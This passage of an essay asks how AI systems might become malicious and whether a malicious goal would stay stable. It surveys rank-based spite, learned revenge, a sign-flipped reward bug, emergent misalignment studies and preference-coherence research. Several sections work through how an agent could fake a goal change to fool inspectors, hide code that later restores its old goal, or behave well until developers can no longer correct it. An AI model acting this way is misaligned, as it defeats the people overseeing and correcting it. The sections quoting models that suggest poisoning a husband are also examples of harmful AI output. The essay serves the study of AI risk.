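The evidence for this route comes from mathematical models and human behaviour. People reject low offers in ultimatum experiments, though they may be objecting to unfairness rather than trying to hurt the proposer. Revenge is better evidence. Deterring others is a likely reason why people evolved to be vengeful, but a 2019 review that Macé and colleagues cite found that people seldom seem to have deterrence in mind. They match the punishment to the offence rather than to what would prevent the next one, and in economic games they take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again. We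 would expect this if a desire that once served a purpose had become a final goal. Nobody knows whether training would do the same to a machine.

### Winning by making others lose

Spite can also benefit an agent when nobody sees it. In a contest, for example, an agent and its rival each have 10 points, and the rival is about to gain 3 more. The agent can either gain 3 points itself or give up 1 point to take 5 from the rival. The first choice leaves them tied at 13, while the second puts the agent ahead, 9 to 8.

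| Choice | Agent's score | Rival's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 3 | 13 | 13 | Tie |
| Lose 1 to cost the rival 5 | 9 | 8 | Agent wins |

Developers who select agents by score will prefer the one that gained 3, since it has 13 points to the other's 9, but those who select by rank will prefer the one that did the damage. After thousands of contests judged by rank, an agent might come to want its rivals to lose as an end in itself, because agents with that desire keep winning.

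An agent trained to defeat rivals might learn to want to hurt them, or it might learn to want only victory and hurt them as a means to it. Training rewards both agents equally as long as harm leads to victory. They would behave differently afterwards, because the one that wants only victory would leave alone anyone who wasn't competing with it.

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes the same problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. Researchers often compare strategies for games by holding tournaments and rewarding the highest-ranked entries. Suppose that players sometimes get a chance to secretly deduct 100 points from an opponent's score without losing any points themselves. Players who wanted only a high score would have no reason to do it, but those who wanted a high rank always would, even if they had to give up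 a few of their own points.

The temptation to be spiteful is greatest when there are only two players, since one's loss is then always the other's gain. It is weaker in a large tournament, where a randomly chosen opponent probably isn't an important rival. Oesterheld thinks spite has mattered little in the simple tournaments held so far because they gave players few ways to hurt others without losing much themselves, but that more complex games could offer many.

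He also proposes splitting 40 entrants into two groups of 20, with each entrant playing only against the other group and ranked only within its own. No entrant then gains by hurting an opponent, but each meets about half as many opponents, so the results are less reliable. Macé and colleagues suggest an even simpler remedy, which is to select agents by their own scores wherever possible. This route to spite may therefore be the easiest for developers to close.

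The incentive follows from arithmetic, but it is much less certain that a trained network would turn it into a lasting desire. Chess programs have trained only on contests and show no ill will, but they could hardly show any because they don't represent their opponents as having interests. Agents that learned to negotiate, trade and compete with each other would be a fairer test. Macé and colleagues say they would have less confidence in their own approach if such agents, even after extensive training, never developed goals that depended on what others wanted. Language models have had less of this pressure because predicting text and answering exam questions give them no rival to harm.

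### Learning revenge from people

A machine that learns by copying people may copy their grudges. Suppose a company trains an AI on records of its best negotiators, and scores it by how closely its choices match theirs. Whenever a supplier cheats these negotiators, they refuse to deal with him again, even when this costs the company a lot of money. An AI that wanted cheats to suffer would match these refusals much better than one that cared only about profit, so training might push the AI towards that desire.

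An AI could learn ill will from people who aren't especially vengeful. Macé and colleagues mention that negotiators often make a "fixed-pie error", overestimating how much of the other side's gain must come at their own expense. An AI that learned from them could come to treat others' gains as bad in themselves. It could also learn ill will from people who rate its answers, if they prefer the ones in which wrongdoers get what they deserve.

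There is much better evidence that machines learn to imitate spite than that they learn to feel or pursue it. Language models can write convincingly as someone bent on revenge, and the researchers who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 found patterns in it for "spiteful" and "vengeful" as well as for "calm". Boudry gives this little weight, because a model will profess undying love when put in a romance and behave like a rogue AI when put in a story about one.

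Imitation of human writing probably explains a good deal of the alarming text that models produce. That is less comforting when the model can send emails and run programs, because a system that plays an avenger well enough will do what an avenger does. Unlike a real avenger, though, it should stop when the story changes. Human writing is also full of forgiveness and kindness, so imitation could give a machine almost any human motive. Developers' later training presumably affects which ones it acts on.

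### Punishment that outgrows its purpose

Macé and colleagues' remaining route is faulty generalisation, in which a machine learns something that works in training and applies it badly elsewhere. One of their examples is grim trigger, a strategy in which an agent cooperates until its partner cheats once, then never cooperates again. If every agent in training follows this strategy, the threat of punishment deters them all from cheating, so none ever has to punish another.

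So training never tests whether the punishment is sensible. An agent that would punish a cheat for a week gets the same score as one that would do it forever. After the developers release these agents, a software fault makes one miss a payment, and its partner punishes it permanently. The threat did no harm in training, but carrying it out now harms both agents indefinitely.

Such an agent is harsh but may not be malicious, since it might just be following a rule. Macé and colleagues suggest it could become malicious because training may favour simpler goals, and "make cheats suffer" may be simpler to learn than working out each time whether a punishment will deter anyone. They think something like this may have happened to people, who often take revenge far out of proportion to the offence. Some religions have condemned sinners to eternal torment.

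Bad generalisation is the easiest route to believe in general, because researchers have plenty of evidence that it happens in machines. The system that went on collecting shields where there were no monsters is a harmless example. A more worrying one is emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. But a machine can generalise badly in countless ways, and only a few of them would make it want to hurt people, so this route is also the hardest to predict in detail.

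### A sign error at OpenAI

A machine could also end up with a bad goal because of a mistake in its code. This happened at OpenAI in 2019, as Daniel Ziegler and colleagues reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to write text that people would rate highly. While tidying up the program, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever people would rate lowest.

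A reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish. But the training also included a penalty for straying too far from ordinary language, and because of how the bug affected both the reward and the penalty, the penalty still kept the model's writing fluent. The raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so with the reward reversed, the model learned to produce nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

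This accident is the closest real-life case to putting a minus sign before welfare, although the sign was in the program that trained the network, not in the network itself. The accident also shows that a reversed goal needn't make a system incompetent.

The model wasn't malicious, though. It had learned to get low ratings and, like the planner that forges questionnaires, had no notion of upsetting anyone. The mistake was also very easy to notice. A much more capable system with a reversed goal might realise that its developers would correct the error, and behave well until they no longer could.

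### People who want a cruel machine

OpenAI produced its obscene model by accident, but some people might want a cruel one. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann worry about people who combine psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and a talent for manipulation. They argue that dictators like Hitler, Stalin and Mao had such traits to a high degree, and that someone similar with control over advanced AI could do even more damage. One of their proposals is to develop tests for these traits that a clever person couldn't cheat.

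A cruel owner doesn't necessarily need a malicious machine, and he might prefer an obedient one. A machine that tortures his enemies on his orders is more like the hired killer, since it would stop if he changed his mind. But an owner who wanted the cruelty to continue after his death would have a reason to build the desire to hurt people into the machine. Progress in AI safety could backfire, because methods for reliably giving a machine a kind goal might work just as well for a cruel one.

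Someone could also breed a malicious machine without knowing how to design one. Boudry describes a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a huge park and fills it with millions of robots that fight for control of a factory, where the winners make more robots like themselves. Boudry thinks this could produce a genocidal superintelligence, although robots that fight only to control a factory might become ruthless without being malicious.

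Some people would certainly try to build a malicious machine. In 2023 an anonymous user set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and gave it goals that included destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons, posted some threats on Twitter and got no further. The user may have been joking, and having instructions to destroy humanity isn't the same as having a settled desire to do so. But of all the ways a machine might become malicious, deliberate design requires the fewest assumptions about how training works. It requires only a person with the motive, the skill and access to a powerful enough system.

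### Evil without a tidy goal

Each of these routes ends with a machine that has a fairly definite goal. People have committed their worst crimes while being far less orderly, and a machine might too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" pursuit of goals. A perfectly clean agent would have one goal and make every decision serve it. A messy agent relies on rules of thumb that work in some situations and conflict in others. People are fairly messy. A man may work all his life to get rich and then leave his wife, knowing that the divorce will cost him half his money.

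Genocide could be a product of this kind of mind. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, wanted to create a perfect farming society. They emptied the cities and forced people who had never farmed to grow the country's rice, and a huge number of Cambodians starved. The regime was organised enough to remake the country but too irrational to see that its plans would ruin it. The Nazis likewise ran a vast system of deportation and murder while believing absurd conspiracy theories about their victims. Perhaps some AI systems will also be capable of carrying out an atrocity and will want to because their thinking is confused.

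The argument shows that an agent doesn't need a single malicious goal to do enormous evil. But messiness can't be the whole explanation, since nearly everyone is messy and very few people organise mass murder. The Khmer Rouge and the Nazis also had hatred and an ideology, and a machine would need something similar, most likely acquired by imitating people. Messiness might then help it persist despite the evidence. In the nearest parallel so far, Claude Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its targets were real, though it did so to finish a task and not out of hatred.

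A superintelligence should be less prone to this kind of confusion, since it would be far better than any human at noticing that a conspiracy theory was false. But that would help only if its hatred depended on believing the theory.

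## Would a malicious goal stay stable?

Even a hatred that was not based on a false belief might not last. According to an old philosophical tradition, evil is self-defeating because the traits that make someone wicked also stop him from carrying out his plans. If that were true of every possible mind, a superintelligence could be malicious only briefly or incompetently.

### The band of thieves

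The best-known version is in the first book of the *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated in *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930). Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, claims that injustice is a strength in people who can practise it on a large enough scale, such as those who conquer whole cities. Socrates gets him to admit that a city, an army or a band of thieves couldn't achieve anything together if its members wronged one another. Socrates concludes that successful thieves must have some justice among themselves, since thoroughly unjust men would have turned on each other first.

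He then makes the same claim about a single person. Injustice makes a man unable to accomplish anything because of "inner faction and lack of self-agreement", and turns him into his own enemy.

The claim about groups is partly right, since a gang whose members constantly rob each other won't last. But Shorey's notes mention a reply from John Locke, who thought that robbers treat each other fairly only because it is convenient. A gang can divide its loot fairly just to keep anyone from going to the police. Malicious agents could likewise cooperate as long as each expected to do more harm with the others than alone.

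Thieves also compete for what they steal, which malicious agents may not have to do. Two thieves can't both keep the same necklace, but if two agents both want the people of a town to suffer, poisoning the town's reservoir satisfies both. Ten thousand copies of a program with that goal would have little reason to cheat each other. Agents that were malicious towards everyone, including each other, would find it much harder to work together, because each would want the others to fail and none could safely share its plans.

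The argument about the gang applies to an individual only if the individual has parts that can conflict. As Shorey points out, Plato pictures a person as many warring members, so a man can be at odds with himself as thieves can be with each other. Some people are like this. A man who wants to humiliate his wife and also wants her to love him will keep spoiling one plan with the other. But the planner with a minus sign before welfare has only one goal, and nothing in it could oppose that goal.

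### Aristotle's two pictures of the wicked

Aristotle seems to have believed both that wickedness causes inner conflict and that it doesn't. In Book IX, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes bad people as divided against themselves and writes that they "are full of regrets". WIST, a website of quotations, lists this translation alongside others that use "remorse" or "repentance", and Harris Rackham's, in which the bad "are always changing their minds". The difference matters because someone can feel remorse for years and carry on regardless, but someone who keeps changing his mind can't be consistently malicious.

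In Book VII Aristotle describes a much more settled kind of wickedness, in a chapter quoted with commentary in the blog post *Nicomachean Ethics VII.8* (2025). He compares an incontinent man, who knows he shouldn't chase some pleasure but gives in and regrets it, with a self-indulgent man, who thinks he is right to chase it. The self-indulgent man "is not apt to repent; for he stands by his choice". Aristotle thinks only the incontinent man can be cured. He compares incontinence to epilepsy, which comes and goes, and vice to consumption, which is continuous.

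His explanation is that a person's ultimate aim works like a starting assumption in mathematics, which argument can build on but can't supply. A friend can reason with the incontinent man by appealing to the right aim he still has. The self-indulgent man has lost that aim, so a friend has nothing to argue from.

Both pictures could be true of different people. To regret a wicked act, someone needs a motive that conflicts with it, and most cruel people probably have one. John, who is horrified by his own pleasure in others' pain, is full of regret. A machine whose only goal was to cause suffering would be closer to the self-indulgent man, except that it would want harm rather than pleasure. It might regret a failed plan, but only because the plan could have made more people suffer.

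Daniel Haybron's view that evil people are consistently vicious also suggests a settled character. If an evil person has almost no concern for anyone, he has few kind motives that could conflict with his cruelty. Bob, who tortures children and volunteers at a care home, has more such motives, but he may never feel a conflict if he keeps the two parts of his life separate, so his cruelty could last just as long. However, Haybron's view is about who counts as evil, and it isn't evidence that evil people stay evil.

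The claim that evil undoes itself therefore holds for groups whose members prey on each other and for minds that also have better motives. It gives no reason to expect a single-minded malicious agent to become unstable.

### Why an agent would protect its malice

An undivided agent might still decide to change. Most theorists expect it not to, for a reason that has nothing to do with stubbornness. When an agent considers replacing its goal, it has to judge the replacement by some standard, and the only standard it has is its present goal. If that goal is *u* and the proposed one is *u*′, the agent compares

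EU(keep) = the expected value of *u* if it goes on pursuing *u*

EU(switch) = the expected value of *u* if it starts pursuing *u*′

Both lines measure the future by *u*. It makes no difference how good the future would look to the agent after the switch.

Dung's football fan keeps his goal for this reason, and a malicious agent would likewise refuse to become kind. A kind agent would also refuse to rewrite itself to want people to suffer, because it would predict that many people would suffer as a result, and it doesn't want that. Neither agent has made a mistake. People who hope a kind superintelligence would stay kind while it improved itself rely on this argument, which is also the reason to worry that a malicious one would stay malicious.

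Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals. A malicious agent would often change its instrumental goals, for example by giving up on the reservoir when the town switched to bottled water. The argument also requires that the agent has a definite goal, can foresee what a change would do, and controls whether the change happens. An agent that rewrote its own code carelessly could damage its goal by accident, though a superintelligence should be good at avoiding that.

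Bostrom lists some situations in which an agent would change a final goal on purpose. One is when the goal isn't worth the memory it takes up. An agent that wanted a particular family to suffer might delete that desire to free some memory, but only after the last member had died and there was nobody left to hurt. Another is when other agents care what its goals are. Bostrom notes that an agent might change its goals to satisfy such preferences or to frustrate them, so a spiteful agent might stay malicious because people wanted it to change.

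### When a milder goal does more harm

The most important exception arises when others can see an agent's goals and act on what they see. Suppose a malicious agent would do 100 units of harm if nobody interfered. People can inspect its goals, and there is a 0.9 chance that they will discover the malice and stop the agent before it hurts anyone. Keeping its goal is then worth

(1 − 0.9) × 100 = 10

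The agent could instead rewrite itself to want only convicted criminals to suffer. Some people would tolerate that goal and might even put the agent in charge of a prison, where it would do 20 units of harm. That is more than the 10 it would do by keeping its present goal, so its present goal gives it a reason to adopt the milder one.

If people had only a 0.1 chance of stopping the agent, keeping its original goal would be worth 90, so it would keep that goal. The two options are equally good when the chance is 0.8.

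| Chance that people stop it | Value of keeping the goal | Value of the milder goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | Change |
| 0.8 | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | Keep |
| 0.1 | 90 | 20 | Keep |

So inspection can make malice milder but can't easily remove it. A wholly kind agent would do no harm, which is worth 0 under the original goal. Even a 1% chance of getting a harmful goal past the inspectors is worth more, so the agent will choose the most harmful goal that people tolerate.

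Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) examine this kind of change in detail in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can reason about any subject. The paper gives three conditions that probably cover most cases in which an AGI would change its goal. The AGI must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goal at least partly.

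They illustrate this with a story about a machine that wants only paperclips. It realises that its programmers will probably switch it off, and considers promising to look after them. They wouldn't believe the promise, because it would have no reason to keep it once it was safe. So it rewrites itself to care as much about their wishes as about paperclips, and it makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change. Later it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but by then it no longer wants to.

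Once a malicious agent has really adopted a milder goal, it has the same reason to protect that goal as it had to protect the old one, so the change can last long after people have lost the power to force such a change.

Miller and colleagues say that their examples violate the orthogonality thesis, because a more intelligent agent would understand bargaining better and change its goal accordingly. A strong version of the thesis says that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, while a weak version says only that there is some environment where each combination is possible. They claim only that their examples count against the strong version. A malicious superintelligence is still possible, and it is easiest to imagine where nobody else is strong enough to matter. They accept that the thesis holds fully in that environment, and they expect an agent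 that quickly became the most powerful in the world to leave its goal alone.

People would therefore have to inspect the agent while they could still stop it.

### Faking the change, or losing control of it

A malicious agent would do better still if people wrongly believed that it had changed. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might sincerely adopt the new goal but hide a program near its code that would later restore the old one. Suppose inspectors have a 0.5 chance of finding this program, and shut the agent down if they do. The plan is then worth at least 0.5 × 100 = 50. If an openly malicious agent has a 0.9 chance of being stopped, this is more than the agent would get by either staying openly malicious or genuinely changing. A genuine change would be the better choice only if inspectors found such programs more than 80% of the time.

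The agent with the milder goal wouldn't want the old one back, though. If it suspected that its earlier self had hidden a program to restore the old goal, it would search for the program and delete it. Miller and colleagues predict that many agents would spend resources on such searches, which would make a reformed agent useful to the people inspecting it.

An agent that changes its goal more than once could also end up with a goal it never meant to adopt. In another of their examples, one machine wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. They form an alliance, and each rewrites itself to value both equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Judged by their shared goal, peace with a huge number of thumbtacks is better than war, so they agree. Each step was reasonable when they took it, but the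 first machine now wants to get rid of paperclips, the only thing it originally cared about.

A similar series of bargains could make a malicious agent kind or a kind agent malicious. Either agent could guard against this by adding a rule at the first change that forbids later changes that are worse by the standard of its original goal. But its partners would then trust it less as an ally, because they would know that its original goal still limited how it could change.

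Competition wouldn't reliably remove malice either. Miller and colleagues imagine a world of many equally advanced machines in which any that falls slightly behind soon dies. They argue that each machine would have to replace almost all of its original goal with whatever made others treat it well. General malice would be a serious handicap, because allies prefer a partner that cares about them. But visible spite can deter attackers, and they quote Omohundro's suggestion that an agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals for this reason. The survivors might be loyal to their allies and sincerely vengeful towards anyone who harmed them.

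Visible malice also makes an agent easy to exploit. In one of the paper's examples, a machine that wants paperclips expects to meet enemies who will try to hurt it, so it rewrites itself to hate green paperclips and lets them see this. The enemies then make green paperclips out of malice, which serves the machine's original goal.

### Pleasure without victims

Some malicious agents might stop hurting people if they found an easier way to get what they want. The theoretical agent AIXI, if it were rewarded for people's suffering, would stop hurting them once it could set its own reward signal. A more realistic machine might do the same if it wanted only to raise an internal signal that goes up whenever someone suffers, and then found that it could set the signal directly. AI researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through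 implanted wires.

| Option | Value of the signal | People who suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Hurt 50 people | 50 | 50 |
| Set the signal directly | 1,000 | 0 |

The machine sets the signal directly and leaves people alone. A second machine has the same signal, but its goal is for people to suffer, and it uses the signal only to keep track of their suffering. Setting the signal directly would make its records wrong without making anyone suffer, so the second machine hurts the 50 people.

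Miller and colleagues argue that wireheading doesn't change a machine's goal. If a machine seemed to want something in the world but was satisfied with a high number in its memory, observers were mistaken about what it wanted. By this reasoning, the first machine, like AIXI, was never malicious in the strict sense.

A developer could find it very hard to tell the two machines apart in advance, because they behave identically, both hurting people, until one of them can reach its own signal. In this case greater intelligence would end that machine's cruelty, though through engineering skill rather than moral insight. The machine might still be dangerous afterwards, because it would have reason to defend the signal against anyone who might switch it off, but it would have no reason to hurt people who posed no threat.

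Human sadists are harder to classify, since they may want both to feel pleasure and to make someone suffer. The sadists who enjoyed their noise blasts less when they heard that nobody had been hurt might not have been satisfied with pleasure alone. An artificial agent with a similar mixture of goals could keep hurting people because it wanted them to suffer.

### Do more capable models have more consistent preferences?

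All of this assumes an agent with a definite goal, which language models might not have. If they became less consistent as they became more capable, lasting malice would be a smaller worry. Researchers have tested this in two main ways, and the results seem at first to conflict.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to reduce the effect of their position. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the answers. In their method each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which allows for some wavering, and the chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

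P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap equal to the square root in the formula gives about 84%.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can describe such preferences. A model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. The rate of cycles in real models fell sharply as they became more capable, to below 1% in the largest. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

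The finding closest to goal preservation is that larger models were more opposed to having their strong preferences reversed. Mazeika and colleagues asked each model to compare other outcomes with futures in which one of its preferences had reversed. They say the result doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. The answers could also come from human writing, since people generally dislike the idea of someone else rewriting their values.

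None of the preferences they found amounts to malice. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. That is disturbing, but it still implies that an American life has some value, so in the notation used for Beth, the model's *w* for Americans was small but positive. Larger models also tended to be more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

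### What a consistent ranking is worth

Forcing a model to choose may create some of the consistency, because repeated forced choices can make a slight habit look like a firm conviction. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with and without a neutral option, and the ranking appeared when models didn't have that option.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) tried to get closer to real choices by making 20 models do the tasks they chose. For example, a model picked one of two questions and then had to answer it. More capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle. Some weaker models tended to choose whichever option was in a certain position, which can produce cycles by itself. Without the six most affected models, the correlation was −0.60, but a second measure based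 only on the models' rank order no longer showed a clear trend. In a separate test with professional tasks, the relationship nearly disappeared once the researchers removed the models with strong position biases. So the trend is probably real for the questions, but the professional tasks provide little support for it.

The preferences were fairly ordinary. Models avoided tedious work, obscene questions, and questions whose answers might cause harm. They preferred abstract topics and tended to choose questions from people who seemed distressed. That last preference doesn't reveal a motive by itself, since a sadist might share it, but the models' aversion to harmful questions makes kindness or mere training a much more likely explanation.

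A more serious doubt is whether a consistent ranking influences anything else a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition. If a model's text won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked highly or one it had ranked low. Other models judged the texts without knowing which outcome was at stake.

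The texts written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could do better work, since urging them to make an effort raised the figure to 76.8%. They did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, and those texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause.

This is good evidence against treating a ranking as a goal. A malicious agent has to work to make someone suffer, not just say that it would prefer it, and these models didn't work harder even for the things they consistently said they preferred. But the experiment tested only the quality of their writing, and a preference might still affect which action a model chooses.

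### Are failures consistent or random?

The other approach starts from mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models that do the wrong thing tend to do the same wrong thing each time. They give a model the same task repeatedly and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures cancel out on average.

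Suppose a hospital machine is meant to deliver each dose of pain relief exactly on time, and it records how many minutes off each dose was, as a positive number if late and a negative number if early.

| Four deliveries | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| 20, 40, 20, 40 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 30, −30, 30, −30 | 0 | 900 | 100% |

The first machine might be malicious or have a slow clock, but something is consistently making it late. The third looks simply unreliable.

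Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, and the researchers usually took at least 30 samples for each. The models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer. To check whether this was just because those questions were harder, the researchers split each question's attempts into longer and shorter ones. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent.

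As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions consistency stayed about the same or fell slightly. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the right point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably. They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

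Critics thought this went too far. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by a LessWrong user called RobertM, points out that a model could have very high error-incoherence while making hardly any errors. A superintelligence that almost never failed could therefore count as less coherent than a person and still be at least as able to carry out a plan. RobertM also argues that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about longer reasoning. Some questions may have more answers that a long argument can make plausible, in which case the result would reflect the questions more than the models.

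In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, members of the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and that some of their writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. They revised the blog post but defended the main finding that smarter models' errors aren't reliably more consistent. They also replied that a deceptive agent would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome.

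That reply works only if researchers measure the right outcome. Suppose the malicious hospital machine delays a dose by an hour when a patient is in severe pain and delivers it on time when the patient is comfortable. Four deliveries might be 60, 0, 60 and 0 minutes late. The variance is 900 out of a total error of 1,800, so half of the error looks random, although the machine chose every delay for the same reason. Anyone who measured the patients' suffering would see the pattern.

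The two lines of research are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's preferences fit together, while Hägele and colleagues measured whether its failures repeat. A person can have clear preferences and still make unpredictable mistakes on a difficult exam. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, mostly on short tasks, but sustained malice would have to persist through much longer ones.

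The evidence on this question is mostly about agents failing to stay on task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes a test in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes through more than 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovered. The survey also reports cases in which an agent's objective silently shifted during a long task. One possible cause is that agents can lose important information when they compress their earlier records to save space. An agent with this weakness might forget its goal, whether it meant to hurt people or protect them.

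Developers have a strong incentive to fix these problems because customers want agents that can finish long projects. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that capable models are still partly incoherent and that their characters can drift in long sessions. It also reports that reasoning reduces the incoherence and that developers increasingly train for consistency. That training could help an agent stick to whatever goal it had. A malicious agent also wouldn't have to be perfectly consistent to be dangerous. One commenter on the *Hot Mess* dispute pointed out that a much more intelligent agent might defeat a more coherent one despite wasting some of its effort.

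## Do present language models show consistent malice?

Some language models already talk like villains, and researchers discovered the best-known way of producing one by accident. Jan Betley, of the non-profit research group Truthful AI, and his colleagues wanted to know how well models could describe their own habits. As Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* recounts, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and some other models on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing an unmentioned security flaw. They reported the results in February 2025, and *Nature* published a version in 2026.

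### From insecure code to threats

The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave hostile answers on subjects unrelated to programming. Their answers included praise for the Nazis and claims that AI should rule the world. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, one model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, because broad misbehaviour had emerged from narrow training.

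Most of the models' answers were still harmless. They gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, told Quanta that the models are "not coherent" and that a user sometimes gets a nice response and sometimes a malicious one.

The team also trained models on two comparison sets. One had the same requests with secure answers. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues explain in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that neither set produced broad hostility in the original tests. The harmful set and the classroom set contained the same flawed code, so the code alone can't have made the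 models hostile. The hostility depended on the model giving that code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

Not all the hostile answers express malice in the strict sense. One model wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it, and explained that this would keep it safe and free, a reason an indifferent agent could also have. The suggestion that a bored user try electrocution is a better candidate for malice, since the user hadn't asked for any harm and the model had nothing to gain. But the model refused when the researchers asked for a napalm recipe, which an agent that wanted people to get hurt should have been glad to share.

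### A character learned from human writing

The same sort of person might be willing to promote both insecure code and human slavery, though the two otherwise have little in common. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) bases its explanation on this connection. Pre-training exposes a model to text by and about a huge variety of people and fictional characters, so it learns to imitate them, much as a novelist does. Later training selects and refines one character, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

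On this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious or incompetent, so training on such programs makes the Assistant more like that person. Someone who writes them for a teacher is only being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to be a bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in the school play.

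Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, each active on only some kinds of text. They compared the features before and after training on bad advice, chose 1,000 of the 2.1 million as candidates, and tested them by steering the model with them.

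The feature with the strongest effect is called the "toxic persona". In ordinary documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause the hostility. The feature existed before the training on bad advice, which suggests that the training strengthened a malicious persona already in the model rather than creating a new one.

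Several of the ten most effective features, though, concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or the mocking dialogue in fan fiction, and steering with the toxic persona produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Someone who gives bad advice as satire doesn't want anyone to follow it. Wang and colleagues also counted an answer as misaligned if it promoted something illegal or unethical, even if it showed no wish to hurt anybody, so their scores measure something broader than malice.

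Anthropic's researchers found what they call persona vectors in much the same way as the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that, for evil, they subtract the model's average activations under instructions to be good from its average activations under instructions to be evil.

The result depends on what the researchers mean by "evil". In *Steering at the Source* (2026), which finds a vector in this way, some instructions tell the model to manipulate people and cause suffering, while another tells it to "derive satisfaction from human pain and suffering". The vector therefore mixes malice with enjoyment of cruelty, so it can't show which of the two a model has. Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic's "evil" vector broke down into features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. They also report that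 the same vectors are involved whether instructions or training make a model behave badly, as we would expect if both bring out a character the model has already learned.

### Is it the character or the mistakes?

If models become hostile because they learn a character, training on an evil character should affect them more than training on errors. Su, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (January 2026). A latent variable is a hidden quantity that influences many visible ones. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and car maintenance. One version of the training used answers that were simply wrong, and the other used answers from a model instructed to be evil.

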